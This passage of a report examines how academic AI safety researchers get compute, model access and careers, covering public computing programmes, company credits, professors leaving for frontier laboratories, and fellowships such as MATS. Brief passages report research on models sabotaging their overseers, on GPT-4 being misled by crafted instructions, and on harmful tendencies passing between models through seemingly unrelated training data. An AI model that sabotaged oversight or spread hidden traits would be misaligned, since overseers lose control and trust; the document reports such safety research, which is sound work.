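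These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company has an interest in showing that its agents are useful. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, agent time is not the same as output, and OpenAI hasn't shown that its staff get 3.1 times as much research done. An agent that spends six hours on the wrong approach adds six hours to the count. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

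A laboratory researcher who uses $600 of model time a day would use $150,000 in 250 working days, more than the median starting salary of an assistant professor. Academics can buy the public versions of the same agents, and a modest subscription may bring much of the benefit. But a professor can't spend $750,000 a year to give five students the same amount of model time. If agents turn out to speed up research a great deal, this difference in spending could matter more than the number of GPUs in the department.

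### How far open-weight models close the gap

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. Such models are the main reason universities can do interpretability and fine-tuning research. A researcher can read the activations, change them, retrain the model, and rerun the experiment five years later on the same version. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in the papers they studied.

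In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at around three months. The second estimate is now a year old, and benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities if their developers tune them for standard tests. Company staff are further ahead than these estimates suggest, because the lag is measured from a closed model's public release. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, outsiders can examine the internals of a comparable model six months after the company's own researchers could.

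A six-month delay in getting access to a model matters little for many safety questions. A professor studying how language models represent falsehoods, for example, can usually work with an older model. The delay matters far more to a researcher testing whether the newest model can help someone build a weapon.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it needs a terabyte of memory, or 13 H100s spread across at least two machines. In the Brown survey, 41% of respondents said their cluster couldn't run a job across several machines. These researchers can't run the best open models on their own hardware, so they study smaller ones or pay a cloud company.

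Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold its training data and the intermediate versions that would show when a behaviour appeared. Pythia and the OLMo models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI come with both, but they are far less capable than frontier models. Researchers also cannot use an open model to learn how well a company's own safeguards work, such as the filters that screen conversations with its chatbot. And universities depend on companies to keep releasing weights, which the companies can stop doing at any time.

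### Public computing programmes

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It provides computing time, models and data from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). The NSF counts over 800 research projects so far. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the number of research teams and educators at about 900. It also lists AI interpretability, security and trust among NAIRR's goals, so safety researchers fit the programme's purpose well.

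Applying to the NAIRR Pilot is far easier than applying for an NSF grant. Proposals are less than three pages long, and at least two reviewers read each one in a roughly monthly round, according to the NAIRR Pilot. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* promised a decision by the end of the month after the deadline, so somebody who applied by 15 October would hear by the end of November. ALCF, a national supercomputing centre near Chicago, states in its *NAIRR Program* rules that awards last 12 months and applicants must be based in the United States. For smaller needs, NAIRR Pilot (2025) introduced start-up awards, which are capped in size and decided within two weeks. They last up to three months, long enough to test code before asking for more.

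NAIRR pools time on many different machines, so its total size is hard to state. One contributor, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million H100 hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That is about 114 H100s running for a year. Divided equally among 900 teams, it would give each team four H100s for less than 12 days. Some teams get much more, because other partners also contribute and the awards are unequal. If a good proposal needs more than a machine can offer, NAIRR moves it to another that can meet as much of the need as possible.

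The government's two latest commitments will increase computing capacity only if somebody else buys the hardware. NSF is giving the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR, but GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains that the award covers operations and coordination, not research or new infrastructure. A separate $100 million programme will support up to ten state and regional computing hubs. According to NSF, its money will go to coordination, training and teaching materials, while states, universities, donors and companies pool the resources to build and run the machines. Good support staff are still worth paying for, since many academics have never used a supercomputer.

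NAIRR's future is also uncertain. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and although NSF is making it permanent, the programme has no basis in law. A bipartisan group of senators this year reintroduced a bill to establish it, as MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports. NSF's older system for sharing supercomputers, ACCESS, has funding only until 2027. Public computing has mostly helped researchers at the leading research universities, which already had the most resources. They made up about 71% of the users of such national systems between 2014 and 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time.

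Britain has put more of its effort into a few large machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the biggest in its AI Research Resource, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s. Under the same assumptions as before, the whole machine could train GPT-4 in about three and a half months and Grok-3 in nearly seven years. No single group will get the whole machine, because UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, awards time through competitive calls. But a project with a 1% share would have 54 chips, more than ten times what the typical respondent in the Brown survey could use. A British safety researcher with a good proposal can therefore run experiments that most American professors can't run in their own departments.

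### University clusters and donated compute

Some universities have bought their own clusters. Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced one of 350,000, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). If thirty groups shared Princeton's cluster equally, each would have ten chips. Swiss universities arranged to share 10,000 H100s through a national programme, and New York State's universities share a supercomputer through a consortium called Empire AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has offered free time on a cluster reserved for AI safety research. It has 256 A100s, which is small by company standards.

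One large advantage of a university cluster over a grant of computing time is that researchers don't need to write a proposal for each experiment, so they can try ideas that a reviewer would have called premature. But chips age quickly, and the university must find the money to replace them every few years.

Donors have begun to give computing time directly. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori has donated computing time worth $108.3 million to universities and nonprofit research institutes, according to Observer. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, this would pay for about 5,000 H100s for a year, nearly as many chips as Isambard-AI has. The foundation bought the time from CoreWeave, a cloud company that runs on Nvidia's technology and in which Nvidia invested $2 billion in January 2026, so the donation also helps a customer of Nvidia. The gift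 covers AI and open science in general, and nothing suggests that much of it will go to safety research.

### Company credits and dependence

Companies also give academics credits, which pay for cloud computing or for queries to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for outside researchers, and NAIRR also provides API credits for their models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. Credits are often more useful than chips to researchers who evaluate models, because they want to test the models that millions of people use.

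Whether researchers are given credits or hardware seems to affect which models they use. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, analysed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite large AI models. They used language models to identify each paper's funders and how its authors had used AI. Papers with company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to work with an open-weight model than otherwise similar papers, while papers whose authors had received hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to do so. They suggest this is because researchers can spend credits only with the company that issued them, whereas a donated GPU can run any model.

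This evidence is suggestive at best. Researchers may apply for credits because they already want to study a closed model, in which case the credits didn't change their choice. About half of the effect disappeared once Trišović and Sivaloganathan accounted for model size. In the 61,689 papers with complete information on the authors' countries, the difference shrank to 1.1 points and could have been due to chance. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and most of the sample was not about safety.

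Researchers are becoming more dependent on companies' models even without credits. Among papers that used or built on a model, the share working with open weights fell from 95.8% in 2018–2022 to 91.8% in 2023–2025. The change was largest in poorer countries outside China, where the share relying on models available only through an API rose from 0.4% to 10.0%. Researchers who can't afford GPUs can still pay for queries, so they depend most on models that they can't inspect or run themselves.

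This dependence is awkward for safety researchers, because they may want to publish unwelcome findings about the company that provides their access. A professor who finds a serious flaw in a model has to consider whether the company will renew her credits. Even if the company never pressures her, its terms of use may forbid the attacks she needs to test, and it can close her account if she tries them without permission. NAIRR provides some protection because peer reviewers judge proposals before a committee matches the successful projects to machines. But every organisation that supplies resources, including companies, has a representative on that committee.

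A company can also withdraw a model at short notice, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating their main result on an open-weight model that they run themselves. The postdoc with 300 pairs of scenarios could do this in a few days on four GPUs. If the effect appears there too, other groups can check her work after the company withdraws the original model.

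## Which researchers leave universities for companies, and what changes in their work

The surest way for an academic to study a company's unreleased models is to take a job there. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI researchers had reached 68% by 2019. They also found that the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021.

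These figures cover AI researchers in general and use the same broad definition of industry as before. Both a Berkeley postdoc who joins METR and a computer vision professor who takes a job at a hospital count as moving to industry. Hospitals matter here because researchers over 45 who left universities tended to go into health care.

### Young researchers and new PhDs

Younger researchers are much more likely to leave. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. If 6.6% left every year and nobody came back, about half the group would be gone in ten years.

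A PhD student who publishes a paper in her third year and joins Google after graduating can count as leaving academia, and most of the people counted aren't professors giving up their posts. The data contain about 12,000 academic AI researchers around 2020, so 3.4% leaving each year is roughly 400 people, very few of whom can have been well known.

Young researchers increasingly choose large, old firms. Before 2017, about 2.6% a year left for companies with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history, and about the same share left for all other employers. By 2021 the rate for large, old firms had risen to 3.8%, while the other rate hadn't changed. Akcigit and colleagues link the rise to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which favours firms with a lot of data and chips. That is plausible, but some of the rise may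 have come from Google moving into the "old" category when it turned 20 in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as old firms, so the data can't show how many people went to them.

Women have become a larger share of AI researchers at universities than in industry. They made up 16% of academic AI researchers in the early 2000s and 29% by 2020, while their share in industry rose only from 19% to 23%. Universities may have hired more women, or women may have left less often, but the published figures don't separate the two.

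The longest data series on new PhDs' first jobs comes from Stanford's AI Index, which uses the Taulbee Survey of American and Canadian departments. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs took a first job in industry and 42% in academia. By 2022, the shares were 71% and 20%. Universities therefore lose many more people at graduation than later, although graduates who never wanted to be professors are not much of a loss to faculty hiring.

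Some analysts think universities' own hiring decisions explain more of the shortage of AI professors than poaching does. A 2022 report co-written by Jack Corrigan concluded, according to a summary quoted on CompTIA's forum, that more computer science PhDs had become interested in academic careers, that universities had not created enough posts for them, and that universities generally succeeded when they tried to hire in AI. The 2025 hiring figures fit this view less well, since the most common reason for an unfilled post was that candidates had turned it down. Corrigan's report also came out before ChatGPT, so it is limited evidence about the present market.

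### What happens to papers and patents

Akcigit and colleagues compared the papers and patents of researchers who moved to industry with those of researchers who moved between universities, as they did for pay. They used an event study, which follows both groups for several years before and after the move and measures how far their output diverges.

They used moves between 2004 and 2018. They left out the year just before each move, when a researcher busy with interviews may get less done, and measured later output against the year before that. For papers and patents, the estimate works roughly like this:

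effect of leaving = (leavers' output after ÷ before) ÷ (academic movers' output after ÷ before) − 1

For example, if leavers went from 2 papers a year to 0.8 while academic movers went from 3 to 3.4, the ratios would be 0.40 and 1.13. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.35, a fall of 65% relative to academic movers. The table gives the published estimates as percentages.

| Years after the move | Papers per year | Patents per year |
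|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25% | +242% |
| 1 | −49% | +1,233% |
| 2 | −59% | +639% |
| 3 | −65% | +530% |

The number of papers fell gradually after researchers left, probably because work they had begun at the university kept appearing for a year or two. The estimated drop in the third year has a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 71%. The chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65%.

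The 530% increase in patents starts from a low base. Before moving, the leavers averaged 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years. The increase brings that to about 0.38, or one every two to three years. The confidence interval is very wide, from roughly +120% to +1,700%. A typical leaver would write about 1.4 fewer papers a year and get 0.3 more patents, so most of her work at the company appears in neither count.

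The comparison accounts for some of the differences between leavers and other academics, but not for a preference for industry. A researcher who is tired of writing papers may leave for that reason, and would have published less anyway. The two groups' output followed similar trends before the move, which is reassuring, although the leavers wrote fewer papers (2.1 a year against 3.4).

Like the pay comparison, the study doesn't count a professor who spends two years at a company and then returns to her department. Because it only includes moves up to 2018, it also doesn't cover people who joined after companies tightened their publication rules. The fall in papers could well be larger for them.

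Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues studied the same question using publication records in *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (2025) and an earlier working paper. They used a survival model, which estimates the chance that a researcher who is still at a university will leave in the next year. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's leading models, were more likely to leave. So were researchers whose work was cited more often, which means that counting departures underestimates the loss to universities.

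Jurowetzki's team also found in the working paper that researchers' citations rose at first after they moved to industry, then declined the longer they stayed. The 2025 paper found that the work of researchers who moved became less novel. This loss of novelty fits with the narrowing of topics in industry, but publication records show only what a company allows its staff to publish. If a company keeps its most original work secret, its researchers' work will look less novel than it is.

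### The professors who left in 2026

The best-known departures are recent, and the evidence on them comes from journalists. In July 2026 The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors who had left or taken leave that year to work for AI companies. It also found more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to a summary by De Agostini (2026) in *Intelligenza artificiale*. De Agostini adds that the true number is probably higher.

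These professors come from many fields. Anthropic hired a Stanford economist, a theoretical physicist from Maryland, a philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin and the head of Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. OpenAI hired mathematicians and physicists, including specialists in black holes and string theory.

Several of the best-known recruits study how AI affects the economy, which is not AI safety research as defined here. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Alexander Imas of Chicago had joined Google, and that Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia had joined Anthropic. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, has said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies, and two of her professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this year (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about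 losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026). Social Science Space (2026) reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to run Anthropic's policy work soon after becoming director of a Stanford research centre for the behavioural sciences.

Laura Bratton of The Information reported on the same wave of departures. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese account of The Information's findings by 张, lists four academics. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and the physicist Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic the same month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave.

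A few dozen professors is a small number compared with the roughly 400 AI researchers who were leaving American universities each year by 2021. But a professor teaches courses, trains PhD students and brings in grants, so losing one may hurt a department more than losing several postdocs.

### Safety researchers among them

Koyejo and Li worked on AI safety in the sense used here, as did Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley. Song had joined Meta by late June, according to a headline linked from 张's article. The three had co-written *DecodingTrust* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, privacy, resistance to hostile inputs and five other areas. GPT-4 did better on most standard tests, but attackers could mislead it more easily with carefully written instructions, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. All three co-founded Virtue AI, a start-up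 that sells security tools for AI systems, so their moves to Meta may be connected.

At Meta, they could still run a study like *DecodingTrust*, with far more computing power. However, readers would reasonably trust it less if it criticised OpenAI, a competitor, or praised Meta. It is also unclear whether they will continue to work on safety, since Koyejo joined the division that builds Meta's most capable models.

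The table lists some of the professors who were already working on safety when they moved to frontier laboratories, or who moved there to work on it. It over-represents people who announced their moves.

| Researcher | University | Company and year of move | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | Texas at Austin | OpenAI, 2022 | Leave; returned in 2024 |
| Sam Bowman | New York University | Anthropic, 2022 | Began as a sabbatical; stayed on |
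| David Duvenaud | Toronto | Anthropic, 2023 | Leave; returned |
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | OpenAI, 2023 | Leave |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Leave |
| Boaz Barak | Harvard | OpenAI, 2024 | Leave; later taught at Harvard while at OpenAI |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | Meta, 2026 | Unclear |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta, 2026 | Unclear |
| Bo Li | Illinois | Meta, 2026 | Unclear |
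| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto | OpenAI, 2026 | Leave |

Unlike most of the others, Tsimerman made his name outside AI safety, in number theory. Minutes after he won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, he announced that he would join OpenAI's safety division. Toronto has lost a mathematician for now, but AI safety has gained a researcher without any university losing one in that field. Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, also came to safety from outside. Both would be missing from a count of departures from university safety groups, though they would appear in a count of professors hired for safety work.

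Accounts of why researchers leave vary. Aaronson argued that a field needs either experiments or a precise theory to make progress, and that language models had made experiments on AI safety possible. 张 attributes all the departures to computing power but quotes neither Li nor Koyejo on why they left. Tiku lists private data, computing resources, better pay and the chance to work on what the companies present as the most urgent problem in the world. Such lists are plausible, but they come from reporters describing a group. Researchers leaving a university also have good reason to talk publicly about the research rather than about company shares.

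Professors who join companies give up some control over their work. Madry, who is known for methods that make models resistant to hostile inputs, went to OpenAI to lead its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The company moved him to a different job in July 2024, less than a year after it announced the team.

### Leave and joint appointments

Many of these people have kept their university posts. Jones, Imas, Korinek and Tsimerman are on leave, Tiku reported, and so is Ronnie Chatterji of Duke, OpenAI's chief economist. A professor on industrial leave works for a company but keeps the right to return to the university. The company usually pays her salary in place of the university. American universities commonly grant such leave for a year at a time, up to about two years in a row, though a dean who fears losing someone may agree to more.

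A professor typically earns a sabbatical after six years of teaching, and the university keeps paying part of her salary during it. She can often spend the sabbatical at a company, which is how Bowman began at Anthropic.

Taking leave suits tenured professors best, since they can try a company job for a year and lose little if they dislike it. An assistant professor takes a larger risk. Her university may pause the tenure clock while she is away, but her students have to manage without her, and if the company blocks her papers, she returns with a gap in her publication record.

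A professor with a joint appointment works for a university and a company at the same time. Geoffrey Hinton kept his Toronto professorship when Google bought his start-up in 2013, and he moved between the two jobs. In 2014 Google DeepMind hired the seven founders of two Oxford start-ups, and the three professors among them kept their Oxford posts, according to 이, in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*. Google also donated $600,000 to Hinton's research group, and DeepMind gave Oxford millions of dollars in research funding.

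A joint contract normally sets how many days a week the professor works for each employer and who owns her inventions. Ownership is hard to determine, because she may have an idea at the university on Wednesday about a problem she was working on at the company on Monday. Universities also restrict her from assigning her students to company projects, since a student whose thesis depends on her approval can't easily refuse.

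Joint appointments may have become less common. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep a part-time university post, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Some professors told Fortune that nothing had changed, but others disagreed, including NYU's Bari, who blamed fierce competition for talent. Akcigit and colleagues found the opposite trend in earlier years, when second jobs' share of academic AI researchers' earnings rose from 6.3% in 2001–2016 to 7.6% in 2017–2021. Those data end before the change Bari describes, and nobody seems to have counted joint appointments since.

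Companies might have become less willing to share researchers with universities because a company that keeps its training methods secret has more to lose. In 2014, a company that published most of its research lost little if a professor who also worked there discussed it with her students. A safety researcher who works only on open-weight models would be easier to share, but she would miss much of what made the company attractive.

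### Whether people come back

Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, doubts that academics will keep bringing experience and insight from industry back to the classroom, a cycle he described to The Information. The hopeful view is that professors who go to companies will return with knowledge that universities can't get any other way. But according to 张, Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues who have joined AI laboratories on leave to stay there. He said that if he had a company's research resources, he would find it very hard to give them up and return to graduate students with little equipment.

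Gonzalez knows the people he is talking about, but his forecast is one person's impression. The Census data offer a rough check. About 70% of the AI researchers who left universities were still in industry within five years, which implies that as many as 30% had returned to universities. Most of those who left had probably resigned or graduated rather than taken leave. Tenured professors on leave may return more often because they have posts waiting for them.

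Company shares, however, give professors on leave a reason to stay at the company. In the earlier pay example, a researcher received $1.2 million of shares that vested evenly over four years, the usual schedule. A professor with that grant who returns after two years, the usual limit on leave, gives up $600,000, about four years of an assistant professor's pay. A university could allow four years of leave, but by then the professor's students would have graduated or found other supervisors, so she might have little reason to return.

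Some safety researchers have returned to universities. Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models could sabotage the people overseeing them. Back in Toronto, he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power, a subject that has little to do with any company's next product. Barak taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025 while keeping his job at OpenAI, where he worked on the same problem.

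These cases show that the cycle can work, but not how often it does. Of the six professors in the table who moved before 2026, two returned full time. Six is too few for a reliable rate, and people who went to companies in 2022 faced smaller gaps in pay and computing power than those who left this year.

Some professors who left for companies have also returned to academia at a different university, so a university that grants leave may not get the professor back. In 2016, Apple bought a start-up founded by Carlos Guestrin, a University of Washington professor, and put him in charge of its machine learning work. The university reportedly received a $1 million endowment for a professorship in his name. Guestrin returned to academia a few years later, but at Stanford.

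### What happens to students and courses

When a professor goes on leave, her department saves her salary and can use it to pay a temporary lecturer. A lecturer can usually take over an introductory course, but a graduate seminar on interpretability is harder to cover, and the department may have to cancel it. De Agostini mentions that universities have cancelled courses for lack of a teacher and that students have fewer chances to work with leading researchers. Because the professor may return, the department can't fill her post permanently. If she resigns after two years and the search for a replacement takes another year, her subject has no permanent teacher for three years.

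A professor who moves to a company may keep supervising her PhD students, but she has less time and can't discuss much of her new work. Students near the end of their PhD can usually finish, but a second-year student may have to change supervisor and topic. In a large machine learning group, someone else can probably take the student on. Many departments have only one professor who works on AI safety, so a student there may have to choose between her topic and her university.

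*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, examines how AI professors' moves to industry affect the start-ups their universities' graduates found. More than 200 AI professors at North American universities moved to industry between 2004 and 2018. About two thirds left their universities entirely, and the rest kept a university role. After the professors left, graduates of the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was strongest when the university lost tenured professors, deep learning specialists or professors at top institutions.

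Gofman and Jin think the students learned less about AI. Their results fit that explanation, and they checked whether problems in the city or the university as a whole could account for the decline. Alternatively, professors may have taken their most enterprising students with them or helped them get company jobs. Those students may have learned plenty but had less reason to start a business. Gofman and Jin did not study safety research directly, but if lost knowledge explains the decline, the same explanation should apply to any subject that students learn mainly from one or two professors.

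Older evidence supports the idea that students suffer most. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities, which created a natural experiment because the professors did not choose to leave. Fabian Waldinger found in 2010 that PhD students had worse careers if their mathematics departments lost eminent professors. In a separate 2012 study, he found no measurable fall in the output of scientists who remained in the affected departments. Circumstances in Nazi Germany were extreme, and students today can talk to an absent supervisor by video. Still, the two results suggest that a department that loses a leading researcher should be more concerned about her students than about her colleagues.

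A departure can also make room for others. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied fields in the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A professor who joins Anthropic can still influence her field, so the effect may be weaker, but the assistant professor who replaces her could well bring a better idea.

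Company hiring can also affect researchers who stay at universities. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who moved from MIT to Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had considered "a future in which they work for Anthropic". He believes this narrows the questions they study and the policies they recommend. A student who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to criticize its safety claims in her thesis. But companies do hire people who have found flaws in their models, so good criticism may improve her chances more than silence would. Casper said publicly in May that he would never work for a big technology company. He would accept such companies' money through a third party because federal funding has become so uncertain.

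### Open research after a move

Academics who move to companies publish less on average, but safety researchers may be an exception. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to hide how they make models more capable than to hide how they make them safer. They may even want competitors to copy their safety methods, since an accident at one company could bring regulation for all. De Agostini reports that what companies still publish tends to concern safety more than the abilities of their most advanced models, which is consistent with the trend Strauss and colleagues found in corporate papers.

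Companies may also have a reason to block safety papers, because the most useful result may be an embarrassing one, such as a test that the company's best model fails. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies, but he is not an obvious opponent of the industry, since he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms. His examples are all policy papers, and companies may be more willing to let researchers publish technical ones.

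Aaronson's main project at OpenAI shows why counting papers may not capture how a researcher's work changes at a company. He designed a watermark that slightly changes how a language model chooses its words. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the right key can test whether the model wrote the text. Aaronson explained the idea in public lectures, and OpenAI built a working version but didn't release it in ChatGPT. A university researcher could have published the same idea but could not have put it into a product used by hundreds of millions of people. For two years Aaronson was close to being able to do that, but the decision was up to the company.

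No published study follows safety researchers as they move from universities to companies, as Akcigit and colleagues did for AI researchers in general. Such a study would need a different measure of output, because databases of academic papers leave out internal tools and can easily miss posts on company websites. A productive safety researcher might therefore seem to have stopped working.

Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing, warned that the flow of talent to companies with closed models weakens the West's ability to compete with Chinese open models. Before Koyejo left for Meta, one of his PhD students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, according to 张. If fewer professors train such models, academic safety researchers will rely even more on the models that Meta or Chinese companies release.

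Some donors are trying to keep open research attractive. The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a billionaire co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, is urging academics to stay out of big technology companies and publish openly. In 2025 he pledged $100 million to a new institute that supports computer science research. That would cover one researcher's salary for about 250 years at the middle of OpenAI's range, if none of it were spent on chips.

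## Nonprofits, government institutes and short fellowships

AI safety researchers who want neither a tenure clock nor a company's publication rules can work at a nonprofit, an option most other AI researchers lack. According to the 2025 estimate described earlier, nonprofits and small companies employed about 330 of the field's 600 full-time technical researchers, more than universities and frontier laboratories combined.

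Donors are the main reason these jobs exist. Few customers will pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its developers. But some wealthy people consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks, and they began funding work on it when few universities took it seriously. Governments and companies also want outsiders to test new models, since a company that tests its own product has a reason to be lenient. The staff tend to be people who want to do research full-time, without teaching or helping to build the systems they worry about. Many of them enter the field through a research fellowship, which takes months rather than the years needed for a PhD.

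### How a fellowship works

MATS, a nonprofit whose name stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, runs the largest programme. It pairs each fellow with a mentor, usually a senior researcher at a frontier laboratory, a nonprofit or a government institute. Applications for the autumn 2026 cohort closed on 7 June, and the programme runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. A successful applicant therefore finishes a first project six months after applying, while someone who decided in the same June to do an American PhD would still be applying for a place.

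Fellows in that cohort receive $5,000 a month, housing, meals and $8,000 a month for compute, according to MATS. They are grant recipients rather than employees. Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-executive director, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that a third party pays the grants, while MATS provides the office, housing and mentors. The fellows' median age is 27. About 15% already have a PhD, and 20% have not finished a bachelor's degree.

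MATS offered places in its summer cohort to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants, or one in 18 (MATS, 2026). In 2022, its first open round, it accepted a third. For the summer cohort, a language model screened out the weakest applicants and scored the rest against written criteria. The best 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

For experimental research, the score that decided who reached the mentors was

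score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience directly matched the mentors' topics, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose a physicist scores 9 for research in a distant field, 6 for technical skills and 7 for soft skills. Her total is 5.85. An applicant with the same technical and soft skills but a research score of 7 for work in AI safety gets 6.65. The discount is reasonable for a ten-week project, which leaves little time to learn a new field, but it counts against accomplished academics who want to switch.

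The organisers don't claim that the process identifies the best researchers. In three cohorts, applicants' results on a standard coding test predicted whether they got in but did not correlate with their mentors' later ratings. The full application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, few of whom did badly on the test.

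Anthropic runs its own four-month programme. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor, usually aiming for a public paper. In one project, fellows gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, though the lists never mentioned owls. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. The fellows found that harmful tendencies can spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data. A PhD student could have done this work, but a fellow starts with a researcher's project idea, about $15,000 a month of computing and no courses.

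Ten or twelve weeks is short for research, so MATS lets fellows apply for a further 6 to 12 months. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the work so far, and about 75% continue. MATS estimates that extensions make up around 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. For most fellows, the programme lasts between nine and fifteen months in total.

### Where fellows go afterwards

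The programmes publish impressive results. Astra, third in the table, is a fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The 2% acceptance rate for Anthropic is Kidd's recollection of another organisation's figure.

| Programme | First phase | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | About 120 in summer 2026 | About 5.5% | 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety |
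| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | About 2% | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time |
| Astra | 5 months | n/a | n/a | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |

The organisations that run the programmes reported all of these outcomes themselves. In January 2026 MATS applied the 80% figure to its alumni in general, but in a June notice it limited the figure to people who had finished before 2025. More recent alumni may still be in extensions or looking for work. Kidd also said the 80% includes independent researchers who live on grants, which is a much less secure position than a job.

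Another problem with alumni surveys is that people with good news are more likely to reply. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 or so worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. A later hand count of 647 alumni from nine fellowships avoided this problem by using public profiles, and it found a retention rate close to the one MATS reports, but it relied on quick judgements about which jobs count as safety. About 30 of the 647 worked at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams.

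There seems to be no reliable breakdown of how many recent fellows went to laboratories, nonprofits and universities. The clearest figures come from MATS, which followed up 18 people about five months after its spring 2024 extension. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, one worked at a technical safety organisation and three had no job yet. The sample is too small to represent the 500 or more people who have now taken part, and the job market has grown since. Still, the four PhD students suggest that a fellowship often comes before a doctorate and doesn't always replace it.

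Anthropic's programme is more obviously a recruiting channel. It began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. If 35% of the 200 who have taken part since then joined the company, that would be 70 hires, a large number compared with the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted there. The rates were higher when the programme was smaller. In March 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reported that over 80% of fellows had published papers and over 40% had joined Anthropic. The company now gives figures of over 65% and over 35%. Recent fellows may not have finished their papers, though a larger programme may also have to take weaker candidates or offer jobs to a smaller share of them.

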